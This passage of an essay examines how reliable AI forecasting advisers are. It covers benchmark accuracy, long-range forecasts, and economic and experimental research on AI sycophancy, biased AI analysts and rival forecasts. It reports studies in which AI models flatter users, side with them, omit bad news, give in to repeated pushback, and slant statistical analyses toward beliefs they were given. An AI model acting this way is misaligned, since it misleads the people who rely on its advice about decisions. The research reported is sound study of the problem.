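AI companies already sell both kinds of forecast. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a separate "decision" function when they control the condition, such as which vendor to pick. Evidence on accuracy is still limited. According to Alexander's essay, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand the idea. The experts Alexander spoke to think AIs are still worse than top superforecasters at this but expect gradual improvement. Their judgment was informal, and the institute is preparing a proper test.

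Causal forecasts are even harder to score. If the manager repairs the pump, nobody will see what would have happened if she hadn't. The institute gets around this by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, in which players build rival civilizations over hundreds of turns. A researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and continue playing.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a written report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. In two small pilots, they changed the saved game, once by switching a civilization's government to a republic and once by adding 500 gold to its treasury. On average, each of the nine models in the main comparison forecast the changed game somewhat better when told about the change.

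Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, did badly in a separate check. Its Brier score was 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with an empty one, so conditional phrasing alone did not worsen its forecasts. When Lee and colleagues told it about the switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360, or 40 on the index, well below what it would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Lee and colleagues call the pilots demonstrations, and the pilots are too small to show whether AIs can reliably forecast the effects of a choice, even in a game.

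### Five years and more

The forecasting contests that AIs have done well in mostly cover short periods. The 297 questions that Metaculus scored in spring 2026 were all about events between January and May of that year. ForecastBench includes some questions with longer horizons, but as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April, the questions with known answers were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

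In the strategy game Freeciv, long-range forecasts can be tested without a long wait. Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 on questions 30 turns ahead and 0.264 on questions 210 turns ahead, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to every question. They made almost no mistakes on questions about the current state of the game, so they understood the reports but failed at forecasting.

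More capable models may not forecast better. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models for a range of values instead of a single probability. The top of the range was a number that the model thought the outcome had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. In one experiment, the models saw the early part of a simulated epidemic, in which infections grew exponentially until public health measures brought them down. The more capable models were better at spotting the growth and raised the top of their range to follow it. When the growth stopped, their ranges were far too high. The correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was −0.62, where −1 would mean that ranking the models by accuracy exactly reversed their ranking by capability. When the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop, the correlation was +0.61.

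Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They gave models house prices from 19 American metropolitan areas for the five years ending in December 2005 and asked for forecasts up to three years ahead. The more capable models again did worse. When forecasting prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices but still extended the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

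The researchers chose housing and hyperinflation because they already knew that those growth trends had broken, so these cases can't show how often an adviser would fail this way. A test on measles avoids that problem by covering every usable season in the United States from 1928 to 1962. In that test, more capable models forecast better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead. The models in these tests usually saw numbers without being told what the numbers measured. Telling them removed the failure for Covid-19 and reduced it for housing, but made no difference for hyperinflation. A real adviser would normally know what it was forecasting, so it would probably do better than the tests without context suggest, though not on everything.

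Yes-or-no scoring can miss this failure. If the question is whether house prices will be higher in three years, two models may both give a probability of 90 percent and get the same score, even if one predicts that prices will double and the other predicts a tenfold rise. In Freeciv, capable models did better on yes-or-no questions and worse on long-range estimates of amounts. Someone deciding how much to borrow or how high to build a sea wall needs the amount. ForecastBench used only yes-or-no questions when the institute announced parity, though the institute planned to add questions about ranges in the fall.

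Evidence from human forecasters covers much longer periods. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would shift. So expertise can help over decades on some subjects. To give the forecasters a fair chance, the researchers chose things that change slowly and rarely, but many consequences of a decision are less stable than national borders.

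Forecasts about AI are also more accurate on some subjects than others. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of the next five years. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions held up, including that chatbots would become agents, but that its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. This is only one person's forecast, but it is a worrying sign for advice on public policy, whose effects depend on what later governments do.

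### Why a 20-year forecast has no track record

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a well-designed experiment on forecasts of ten years or more would take at least ten years to give a result. The problem is worse for AI advisers. If one tells a town in December 2026 that the sea will probably top its wall by 2046, the town has to decide what to do long before anyone can check the forecast, and by 2046 the company that made the AI will have replaced it many times. Even then, a single result would be little evidence of whether the AI was generally reliable. The town would want to see dozens of old 20-year forecasts from the same system.

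Asking today's AI to forecast the past, such as 2006 to 2026 using only what people knew in 2006, isn't a reliable test of its long-run forecasting. Its training data covers those years, and it can't reliably exclude that information from its forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52 percent gap in Brier scores when models were told to answer as if they lacked such information. A model trained only on older text would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't be the model giving the advice.

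Another shortcut is to compare forecasters with each other, as Alexander did with the 7 percent forecast about colds in 2040 from *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A second AI gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could have relied on the same evidence and made the same mistake.

For rare disasters, even waiting for the outcome may not show which forecaster was better. Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has had a group of AI models forecast catastrophic risks every week. Its launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), mentions that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 percent. Suppose another forecaster says 5 percent and no catastrophe happens. The experts' Brier score will be 0.000009 and the other forecaster's 0.0025. Both are close to zero,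 the perfect score, although one forecast was about 17 times higher and a government might have acted very differently on it.

Long-run effects are easier to forecast when the same thing has happened many times before. If a manufacturer knows how long thousands of its pumps lasted, an AI adviser can use those records to forecast the life of a new one. The plant manager can also check the forecast while the pump is in use, by seeing whether vibration and leaks increase as the adviser predicted. An adviser would have much less evidence for forecasting the effects of a country's new pension system or a new kind of weapon.

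### Forecasts of AI

Good forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress over short periods. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. In November the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with AI. That forecast had a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, or 5 on the index.

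Events that a careful forecaster gives a 5 percent chance will sometimes happen, so this miss alone proves little. A run of misses in the same direction is harder to put down to chance, although Alexander says some experts don't think there is a general problem.

Errors in forecasting AI progress can cause errors in forecasts on other subjects. Over 20 years, AI could change what repairs cost, which products people buy and whether the chemical plant still has customers. An adviser that underestimates how fast AI will improve may therefore be wrong about the plant in 2046, even if it understands chemicals perfectly. The three-year forecast for the pumps is more reliable because AI progress won't affect how fast they corrode.

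## Whether people choose advisers who tell them bad news

An adviser can make a good forecast and then soften or omit it because the person asking would rather hear something else. If people prefer advisers like that, companies that sell candid ones will lose customers. Researchers use "sycophancy" for an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. Economists had reasons to expect something similar long before chatbots, and several experiments have now tested how much sycophancy AI users want.

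### Why a candid adviser might lose out

Employees can have a reason to flatter their boss even when she sincerely wants the truth. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that workers have a reason to agree with their supervisors when firms judge performance by the supervisor's opinion. In the basic model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss needs to estimate a number, such as how many years a pump will last. She has a rough estimate and wants an employee to work hard on a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can only judge his work by how close his answer is to hers.

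If a boss thinks a pump will last eight years and her worker's inspection suggests three, a worker who knows her view will look more competent by saying five or six. She then loses some of the information she pays him for. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. A company that trains its AI on users' ratings puts those users in the boss's position, because they usually rate an answer before they know whether it was right. They would rate a forecast for 2046, for example, 20 years before they could check it.

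*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) summarizes a related reason from Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's 2006 model of media slant. In the model, a source reports which of two things is true, and readers use the report to judge both the facts and the source. They think better of the source when its report matches what they already believed.

For example, suppose the plant manager thinks a pump has an 80 percent chance of lasting the year, and her adviser is equally likely to be perfect or to be right only 70 percent of the time. A perfect adviser would predict failure 20 percent of the time. The weaker one, reporting honestly, would predict it 38 percent of the time, because it would mistakenly predict failure for many sound pumps. If her adviser predicts failure, she should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that it is perfect from 50 percent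 to about 34 percent. If it predicts that the pump will last, she should raise that estimate to about 56 percent. Her reasoning is correct, but it gives an adviser that wants to keep her as a customer a reason to hold back bad news. If the pump then fails as predicted, her estimate that the adviser is perfect should rise to about 59 percent, but with a long-range forecast she may drop the adviser long before then.

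Some people would rather not have the forecast at all, even if it is free and they could ignore it, because bad news is unpleasant to hear and can take away an excuse. Once the manager has asked about the pumps and received a written answer, she can't say later that nobody warned her. People who do hear bad news may also give it too little weight. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites several experiments in which people sometimes believed good news more readily than bad.

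### People trust an AI that takes their side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that AI users reward flattery. The researchers compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from humans and found that the models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had decided that every writer was in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51 percent of the time.

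The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. One used written scenarios. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds of conversation, with either a sycophantic AI or one that disagreed with them. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been, and were half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. Even so, they rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again for similar questions. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) put the difference between models and humans at 49 percent and report three experiments with 2,405 people.

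People who talked to the sycophantic AI described it as "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who talked to the other AI. This makes it less likely that competition will favor candor, because customers won't leave an adviser for flattering them if they think it is being frank.

However, the researchers had instructed the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. The experiments therefore show that people prefer an AI that takes their side to one that takes the other side, but not that they prefer it to an adviser that weighs both.

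### Flattering advice still brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann compared AI advice with no advice. In March 2026 they gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to give a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. One version of the chatbot resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

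The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, since 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet its advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, closing roughly a fifth of the gap of about 1.03 standard deviations that existed without AI. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent had expected sycophantic advice to push the two groups further apart. The effect falls to 0.13 standard deviations if the three tasks with only two options are scored by how sure people were instead of by what they chose. In tasks with a right answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot also made smaller errors.

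The more flattering version raised supporting arguments 77 percent of the time, and it left the gap about as large as it would have been without any AI. So even strong flattery only canceled the benefit of the advice.

Users also didn't prefer the more flattering chatbot. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were slightly less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they are evidence against the idea that users always want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but models have shown no significant trend toward more sycophancy since 2024. Competition has apparently not made AI increasingly flattering, though it hasn't produced a model that gives both sides equal space.

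The experiment also tested, in a limited way, whether people avoid advice that might change their minds. Before each of the first nine decisions, people said whether they would rather talk to the AI about that task or a later one. They showed no sign of avoiding the AI on tasks where it would pull them away from their initial leaning. But few of these tasks could have led to news that anyone would dread, such as a forecast of poverty in old age.

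### How people might see through flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their result with a model in which people expect flattery and correct for it. Suppose one manager thinks a pump will last eight years and another thinks four. The AI's evidence points to five, but it shifts its answer one year toward each manager's guess, so it tells the first six and the second four. Both managers know it does this, so they undo the shift and arrive at five. If each averages that with their first guess, they end up at 6.5 and 4.5 years, which is two years apart instead of four.

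In this model, flattery pushes people apart only when there is more of it than they expect. If the AI shifts its answers by three years to flatter the managers, and they still correct for only one, it tells one manager eight years and the other two years. They adjust these to seven and three and end up at 7.5 and 3.5, as far apart as when they started. The more flattering chatbot had roughly this effect.

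The model also predicts that people who underestimate the flattery will converge less. In the experiment, people who used AI at least once a week converged by 0.26 standard deviations, and people who used it less often converged by 0.10. This fits the model if frequent users have learned to expect flattery. But the infrequent users also found the conversations less useful, so they may have converged less because they gave the advice less weight.

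A more serious problem is that people can correct a number more easily than an omission. A manager who knows that her adviser is an optimist can take a year off its estimate, but she can't work out that it didn't mention a cracked valve. The more flattering chatbot mentioned fewer facts than the ordinary one and gave the right answer less often in tasks that had one.

### The tasks about saving and delay

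Three of the 30 tasks involved saving or waiting. In one, people divided $2 between money now and money in a week with 2 percent interest. In another, they named the payment today that would be worth as much to them as $100 in six months. In the third, they played a farmer who divides 100 barrels of water between summer and fall without knowing what the fall weather will be. The ordinary chatbot did not push people significantly further apart in any of the three. Only one of the 30 tasks, in which people said how much they would pay for coffee, showed even weak evidence of that effect.

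However, advice can bring people's choices closer together without making them more patient overall. If a saver and a spender both move toward the middle, the spender saves more but the saver saves less. In the five tasks that Conlon and Schwardmann class as financial, including the $2 decision, the gap narrowed by 0.15 standard deviations, which was only marginally significant. Nearly all the movement came from people who had leaned toward the higher answer, which in some of these tasks meant saving more or investing more in shares. The five tasks are too varied to show that the chatbot made people less patient, but there is no sign that it made them more patient.

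The stakes were also very small. Someone who waited a week for the whole $2 gained 4 cents, and a person who won't wait a week for 4 cents may still save sensibly for retirement.

### Why the experiments differ

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues asked people about personal conflicts, where a candid answer may be that the user behaved badly. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks posed little threat to anyone's self-image. In their tasks that involved moral or social choices, the narrowing was only 0.07 standard deviations. Both that narrowing and its difference from the narrowing in the other tasks could have been due to chance. Cheng and colleagues also measured attitudes and intentions, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured choices, most of which could affect participants' pay.

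The findings probably differ mostly because the studies used different comparison groups. A mildly one-sided adviser can leave people surer of themselves than a harsh critic would, but less extreme than they would be with no adviser. The findings about what users want are compatible for a similar reason. People may prefer a supportive AI to a condemning one, but not want more support than ordinary chatbots already give.

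*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026), a study of everyday tasks, supports this reading. Each participant used one of four versions of the same AI. One had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. About 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day workweek with the AI, and about 200 others used it to improve emails, including a complaint about noisy neighbors. People rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions. But they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than that version. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

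The ordinary version was far from candid. In a separate test, a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the accurate version was right 82 percent of the time, the ordinary version 60 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 percent. So the plant manager may not need to seek out a flattering adviser, because an ordinary one may give in if she objects to a forecast often enough.

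### Three weeks with a flattering adviser

People might tire of flattery once they have had time to notice it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this over three weeks with 1,364 Americans in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. Some talked to a sycophantic AI, some to a neutral one and some to one that challenged their views, while a control group had no AI. The conversations covered questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because uncritical support for them could do real harm.

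Participants who used the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one did, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. Their sense that it understood them grew over the three weeks. They became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people. But three weeks is too short to see the results of most bad long-term advice. Someone who puts off saving for retirement on an AI's advice, for example, won't feel the effects for decades.

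In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI, without labels, and choose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was the most popular, chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often called its advice the most objective.

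About 45 percent of people chose something else, so a market could support candid advisers as well as flattering ones. That may not help much with short-termism if the people who most need bad news are the least likely to pick an adviser that gives it. A firm's board can avoid this problem by choosing the adviser its managers use, but a saver usually has to choose her own.

### Checking only the alarming answers

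AI companies can have a reason to supply agreement even to users who don't care for it. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, published in December 2026, a company advertises what its AI does best, such as advanced mathematics, and the user has to guess how reliable it is on her own subject. The company wants her to think it is just as good on her subject as on the one advertised.

Suppose the plant manager expects a pump to last eight years, and the AI's evidence points to three. A very reliable AI would give that evidence a lot of weight and might answer four. A less reliable one should stay closer to her expectation and might answer six. An answer far from her expectation is therefore a sign of quality, so a company whose AI is less reliable about pumps has a reason to make it exaggerate, perhaps by answering five. This reverses Gentzkow and Shapiro's result because their source could only name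 one of two possibilities, while the AI gives an estimate.

The company's best policy then depends on how the manager checks the answers. If she checks them all at the same rate, the company still does best to exaggerate, though by less. If she checks surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company may do better to move some answers toward her own view, because she will check those less often and a check tends to expose a weak AI. The AI might then say seven years, even though she has never rewarded it for agreeing with her.

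Checking answers this way can be rational. Cheng and Reshidi give the example of a user who takes the blame for an error only when the AI's answer led her to depart from the status quo. Similarly, if the plant manager spends $2 million because an AI forecast that the pumps would fail, somebody will ask her why, but probably nobody will if she spends nothing because it forecast that they would last. So she has good reason to double-check an alarming forecast and accept a comforting one. If many customers do the same, comforting forecasts become safer to sell than alarming ones.

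In the model, checking every answer at the same rate would remove the sycophancy but leave some exaggeration, which suggests that users should check some reassuring answers too. This result is theoretical and assumes that users know how the company has told its AI to report. A real case gives some support to a simpler cause of sycophancy, which is giving too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI partly blamed this for the sycophancy of a ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025, as Cheng and Reshidi note.

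### Flattery on request

Suppose the manager has had a terrible week and asks her adviser to tell her that the pumps will be fine. If she already knows the risk and only wants encouragement, an AI that encourages her is still intent-aligned. But if she will use the answer to decide on repairs, she also wants it to be true, and an adviser that takes her request literally and reassures her regardless is ignoring her purpose.

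The experiments mostly concern flattery that nobody requested. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted in AI. Yet many people prefer a flattering AI once they have talked to one. An adviser that followed people's stated wishes would be candid, while one that followed their choices and ratings would often flatter them. Christiano's definition doesn't settle which of the two is aligned. The case for candor is stronger when users think the flattering AI is objective, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did, because those users haven't knowingly chosen flattery.

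An adviser whose aims differ only slightly from its principal's may also slant its advice. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an adviser knows more than the principal about several projects and wants the best one, but ignores what the principal would gain by rejecting them all. It sometimes recommends the project that looks better to the principal, even when another would be better for both. If the plant manager's adviser cared about the pumps but not about the money she could save by leaving them alone, it might recommend the repair she was most likely to approve, even if another would work better.

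A candid adviser could try to be warm while leaving nothing out. Conlon and Schwardmann's results give this some support, because the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than the amount of flattery did. An AI might therefore be kind to the manager without misleading her, as long as it still told her about the pumps. But Naveed and Fain told their accurate AI to remain respectful, and people still found it less respectful than the others. Some users may take disagreement itself as disrespect.

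The manager may also want candor in January, when she has no target to worry about, and comfort in March. An adviser could ask her in January which wish it should follow if they conflict. If she chooses candor, the adviser has a good reason to bring up the pumps in March, even if she asks for comfort then. If she wants comfort both times and understands what she is giving up, the board would have to get the forecast from its own adviser.

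## What happens when each side has its own AI forecast

If the plant manager's AI adviser predicts that the pumps will last and the board's predicts that they will fail, somebody has to decide which forecast to believe. Cheap forecasts will make such disputes more common, because anyone who dislikes one forecast can buy another. The downsides of a decision may even become harder to see as forecasts multiply, since people who want different decisions will publish different forecasts.

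### The best of 20 honest runs

Suppose a town is considering a sea wall that would cost $10 million and prevent $12 million in flood damage, so it is worth building. An AI forecaster's estimates of the damage prevented are honest and right on average, but they vary from run to run depending on its assumptions about storms, tides and house prices. The estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $3 million, so about two thirds of them fall between $9 million and $15 million.

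A group that opposes the wall runs the forecaster 20 times and publishes the lowest estimate. The lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the group publishes a figure of about $12 million − (1.87 × $3 million) = $6.4 million. A group that wants the wall does the same with its highest estimate and publishes about $17.6 million. Neither group has tampered with a run. At the $8 that Alexander paid for a forecast about colds, each has spent $160 to shift the figure by $5.6 million. A single run has a 25 percent chance of valuing the wall at less than it costs, so the opponents had a 99.7 percent chance of getting at least one such estimate in 20 runs.

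The town could average the two published figures and recover the $12 million estimate, but only because both groups ran the forecaster equally often. If the opponents spend $8,000 on 1,000 runs, their lowest estimate will be about $2.3 million. The average then falls just below $10 million, and the town rejects a wall it should have built. It could correct for this if it knew how many runs each group had made, but only the groups know that.

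Runs that share most of their assumptions will vary less than this, so an advocate gains less by picking the best one. The advocate can get around that by changing the assumptions.

### AI analysts with opposite beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and opposite beliefs. One question was whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. Each agent read a short paragraph stating its belief and was told to analyze the data rigorously. It then fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration lowers it. The gap between them was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams who had studied the same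 data. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

The agents barely differed in the first round. They diverged as they chose which models to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report. One anti-immigration agent took a simple negative result as evidence for its view. A pro-immigration agent saw nearly the same result, attributed it to differences between countries and tried another model.

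Across four questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the reports, and at least two of three human experts passed 31 of the 40 reports they checked. The reviewers saw roughly what a reader of a published paper would see, so they didn't see the 99 models the agent left out. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

Belief alone mattered less in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), which covers nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets. Telling an AI that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher among AIs encouraged to hunt for support than among those told it was implausible. Advocates will presumably ask their AIs for support, so the larger effect is more relevant. Both experiments concern past data, but policy forecasts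 usually rest on analyses like these.

### Rival forecasts of two tax laws

Advocates could choose their forecasts long before they had AI. When Congress debated a large tax cut in 2017, the main forecasters agreed that it would cost about $1.5 trillion over ten years if it had no effect on growth. They disagreed about how much of that cost faster growth would offset.

Congress's official estimate came from the nonpartisan staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation. Their *Macroeconomic Analysis of the Conference Agreement for H.R. 1* (2017) estimated that the bill would increase output by 0.7 percent on average, which would recover $451 billion in revenue but add $66 billion in interest on the debt, leaving a cost of nearly $1.1 trillion. The Tax Foundation, a research group, expected more growth and put the cost at $448 billion. The Treasury Department's one-page *Analysis of Growth and Revenue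 Estimates* (2017) found that the Senate's version would instead raise $300 billion.

The Treasury got this result by comparing the 2.9 percent annual growth rate in the president's budget with an earlier projection of 2.2 percent. It attributed part of the difference to deregulation, infrastructure and welfare reform, none of which the tax bill would enact. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities objected in *Treasury “Analysis” of Tax Bill Assumes What It Claims to Prove* that the Treasury had assumed the growth and then calculated the revenue from it.

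The official estimate also depended on judgment. The Joint Committee's staff averaged three models, weighting two at 40 percent each and the third at 20 percent. In one model people expect today's conditions to last forever, and in another they foresee the future perfectly. The staff explained their weights, but an advocate could weight the same respectable models differently.

Supporters of the bill used this uncertainty against the official estimate. According to the Congressional Record (2017), one senator responded to the estimate by saying that economic modeling is "notoriously difficult". In a speech published by GovInfo, an opponent of the bill said that Republican leaders had circulated talking points questioning the Joint Committee's legitimacy.

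Senator Bob Corker, a Republican who had said he wouldn't support a bill that added to the deficit, wanted a "trigger" that would raise taxes automatically if growth fell short of a target, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Senate GOP tax plan hits deficit snag, leaving leaders scrambling* (2017). Anyone sure of the optimistic forecasts should have thought the tax increases unlikely. Conservatives disliked the trigger, though, and it appeared dead after a ruling by the Senate's parliamentarian. Corker voted against the Senate's bill, but on December 15 he announced that he would vote for the final version, calling it "a bet" (The Washington Times, 2017). The Joint Committee published its growth analysis of that version a week later.

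The forecasts for the 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, were even further apart. This table uses figures collected in the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CEA's Fantastical Economic Assumptions*. The middle column shows how much the bill's economic effects would reduce its ten-year cost, so a negative figure means they would increase the cost.

| Forecaster | Reduction in cost ($ billions) | Effect on output in about 2034 |
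|---|---|---|
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | 2,200 | +2.6% |
| Tax Foundation | 905 | +1.1% |
| American Enterprise Institute | 356 | +0.4% |
| Tax Policy Center | 214 | +0.4% |
| Joint Committee on Taxation | 103 | +0.2% |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | −411 | +0.4% |
| Congressional Budget Office | −432 | +0.4% |
| Yale Budget Lab | −861 | −0.1% |

The forecasters studied different versions of the bill, and some covered only its tax provisions. But the five positive estimates all leave out the cost of higher interest rates on the new debt, and the three that include it are all negative. A legislator who saw only the figures couldn't know this.

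The table also hides some agreement. Even the White House's economists thought the tax provisions would cost about $2 trillion after counting growth. In the Council of Economic Advisers' *The One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), debt falls as a share of the economy only with the help of tariffs, spending cuts, deregulation and energy policy. So a legislator could have learned from any of the eight that the tax cuts wouldn't pay for themselves. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, budget director Russ Vought nevertheless wrote that the bill reduced deficits, a claim based on comparing it with a future in which the expiring tax cuts continued anyway.

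Events haven't settled the argument. The White House had projected growth of about 4 percent a year, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Trump CEA Projections Tracker* puts actual growth at 2.2 percent in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. But the committee warns that such a miss doesn't necessarily discredit a projection, because many unrelated changes in legislation, administration and the economy can affect the outcome. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2026) includes a similar comparison in the White House's favor, a chart showing that growth after the 2017 law exceeded earlier forecasts. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the law in question.

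### Disputes that forecasts can't settle

Daniel Sarewitz argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that more research can prolong a dispute of this kind. Each side can find legitimate facts that fit its values, because nature is complicated and scientific disciplines differ. People then argue about the science when they disagree about what matters, and every new study gives them more to argue about. Sarewitz thought they should first discuss their conflicting values openly, and then science could help them pursue the goals they agreed on.

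This fits the tax debates fairly well. A senator who thinks lower taxes are worth $1 trillion of debt can support the cut without believing the Treasury's page, but a tax cut that pays for itself is easier to defend. The argument is weaker where people already share a goal. If everyone at the chemical firm wants to avoid a $10 million loss, a better forecast of when the pumps will fail could end the dispute.

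### When competition brings out the truth

Economists have also found conditions under which rival advocates reveal the truth between them. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied advocates who can hide facts but can't lie about them. If a single seller stays silent about a pump's quality, a skeptical buyer can assume the worst. The seller of the best pump then has a reason to prove its quality, as does the seller of the next best, and so on down. This requires a shrewd buyer who knows what the seller could have disclosed. Competition can protect a naive buyer if, whenever she is about to make a mistake, someone who knows the relevant facts would gain by correcting her.

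Cheap AI makes that correction easier. The supporters of the sea wall can't see the runs their opponents hid, but they can do 20 of their own for $160 and publish them all. The town still has to understand why 20 ordinary estimates are better evidence than a single extreme one.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica, 2017) models advocates who decide in advance what information to produce. Adding competitors doesn't reduce what the listener learns if each advocate can supply any missing information without the others' help. If two advocates both disclose everything, neither can hide anything by staying silent, so full disclosure is a stable outcome.

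*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies. Suppose a doctor is choosing between drug A, which would do her patient 6 points of good, and drug B, which would do 5. Each drug's maker offers her an AI adviser. Each maker counts the patient's benefit, but adds 3 points if she prescribes its own drug and subtracts 3 if she prescribes its rival's.

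| Prescription | Value to patient | Value to A's maker | Value to B's maker | Makers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Drug B | 5 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

Neither maker shares the doctor's aims, but the average of the two makers' aims matches hers exactly, because their commercial interests cancel out. If she is about to prescribe B by mistake, A's maker gains 7 points by having its AI tell her the truth. More generally, anything that makes the doctor better off raises the makers' average payoff, so at least one of them gains from it. She therefore can't be left with bad advice in an equilibrium, where neither maker would gain by changing its AI alone.

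The general condition is that some weighted average of the companies' interests comes close to the user's. If *u* is the user's payoff from action *a* in state of the world *y*, and *Uᵢ* is company *i*'s payoff, there must be weights *wᵢ* that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|Σ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε for every *a* and *y*.

If an honest adviser could also lead the user to her best action, the user will do at most 2ε worse in any equilibrium than she would with a perfectly aligned adviser.

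This condition is hardest to meet for long-run consequences. If no company gains or loses from anything that happens after 2040, no average of their interests will include a flood in 2050, and none of them has a reason to mention it. The model also assumes that the doctor knows how each AI behaves and that she responds as well as possible. Another version lets her test all the AIs and then use only the best one, but a town can't test forecasts for 2046 that way.

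The follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), adds many users who want different things. If companies can tailor their AIs to each user, competition can still serve everyone nearly as well as an aligned AI would. But if each company has to offer everyone the same AI, users learn almost nothing in some equilibria, because a company may withhold a useful fact from all of them to stop some from acting on it. A forecast published for a whole country seems closer to this second case.

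### AI debate

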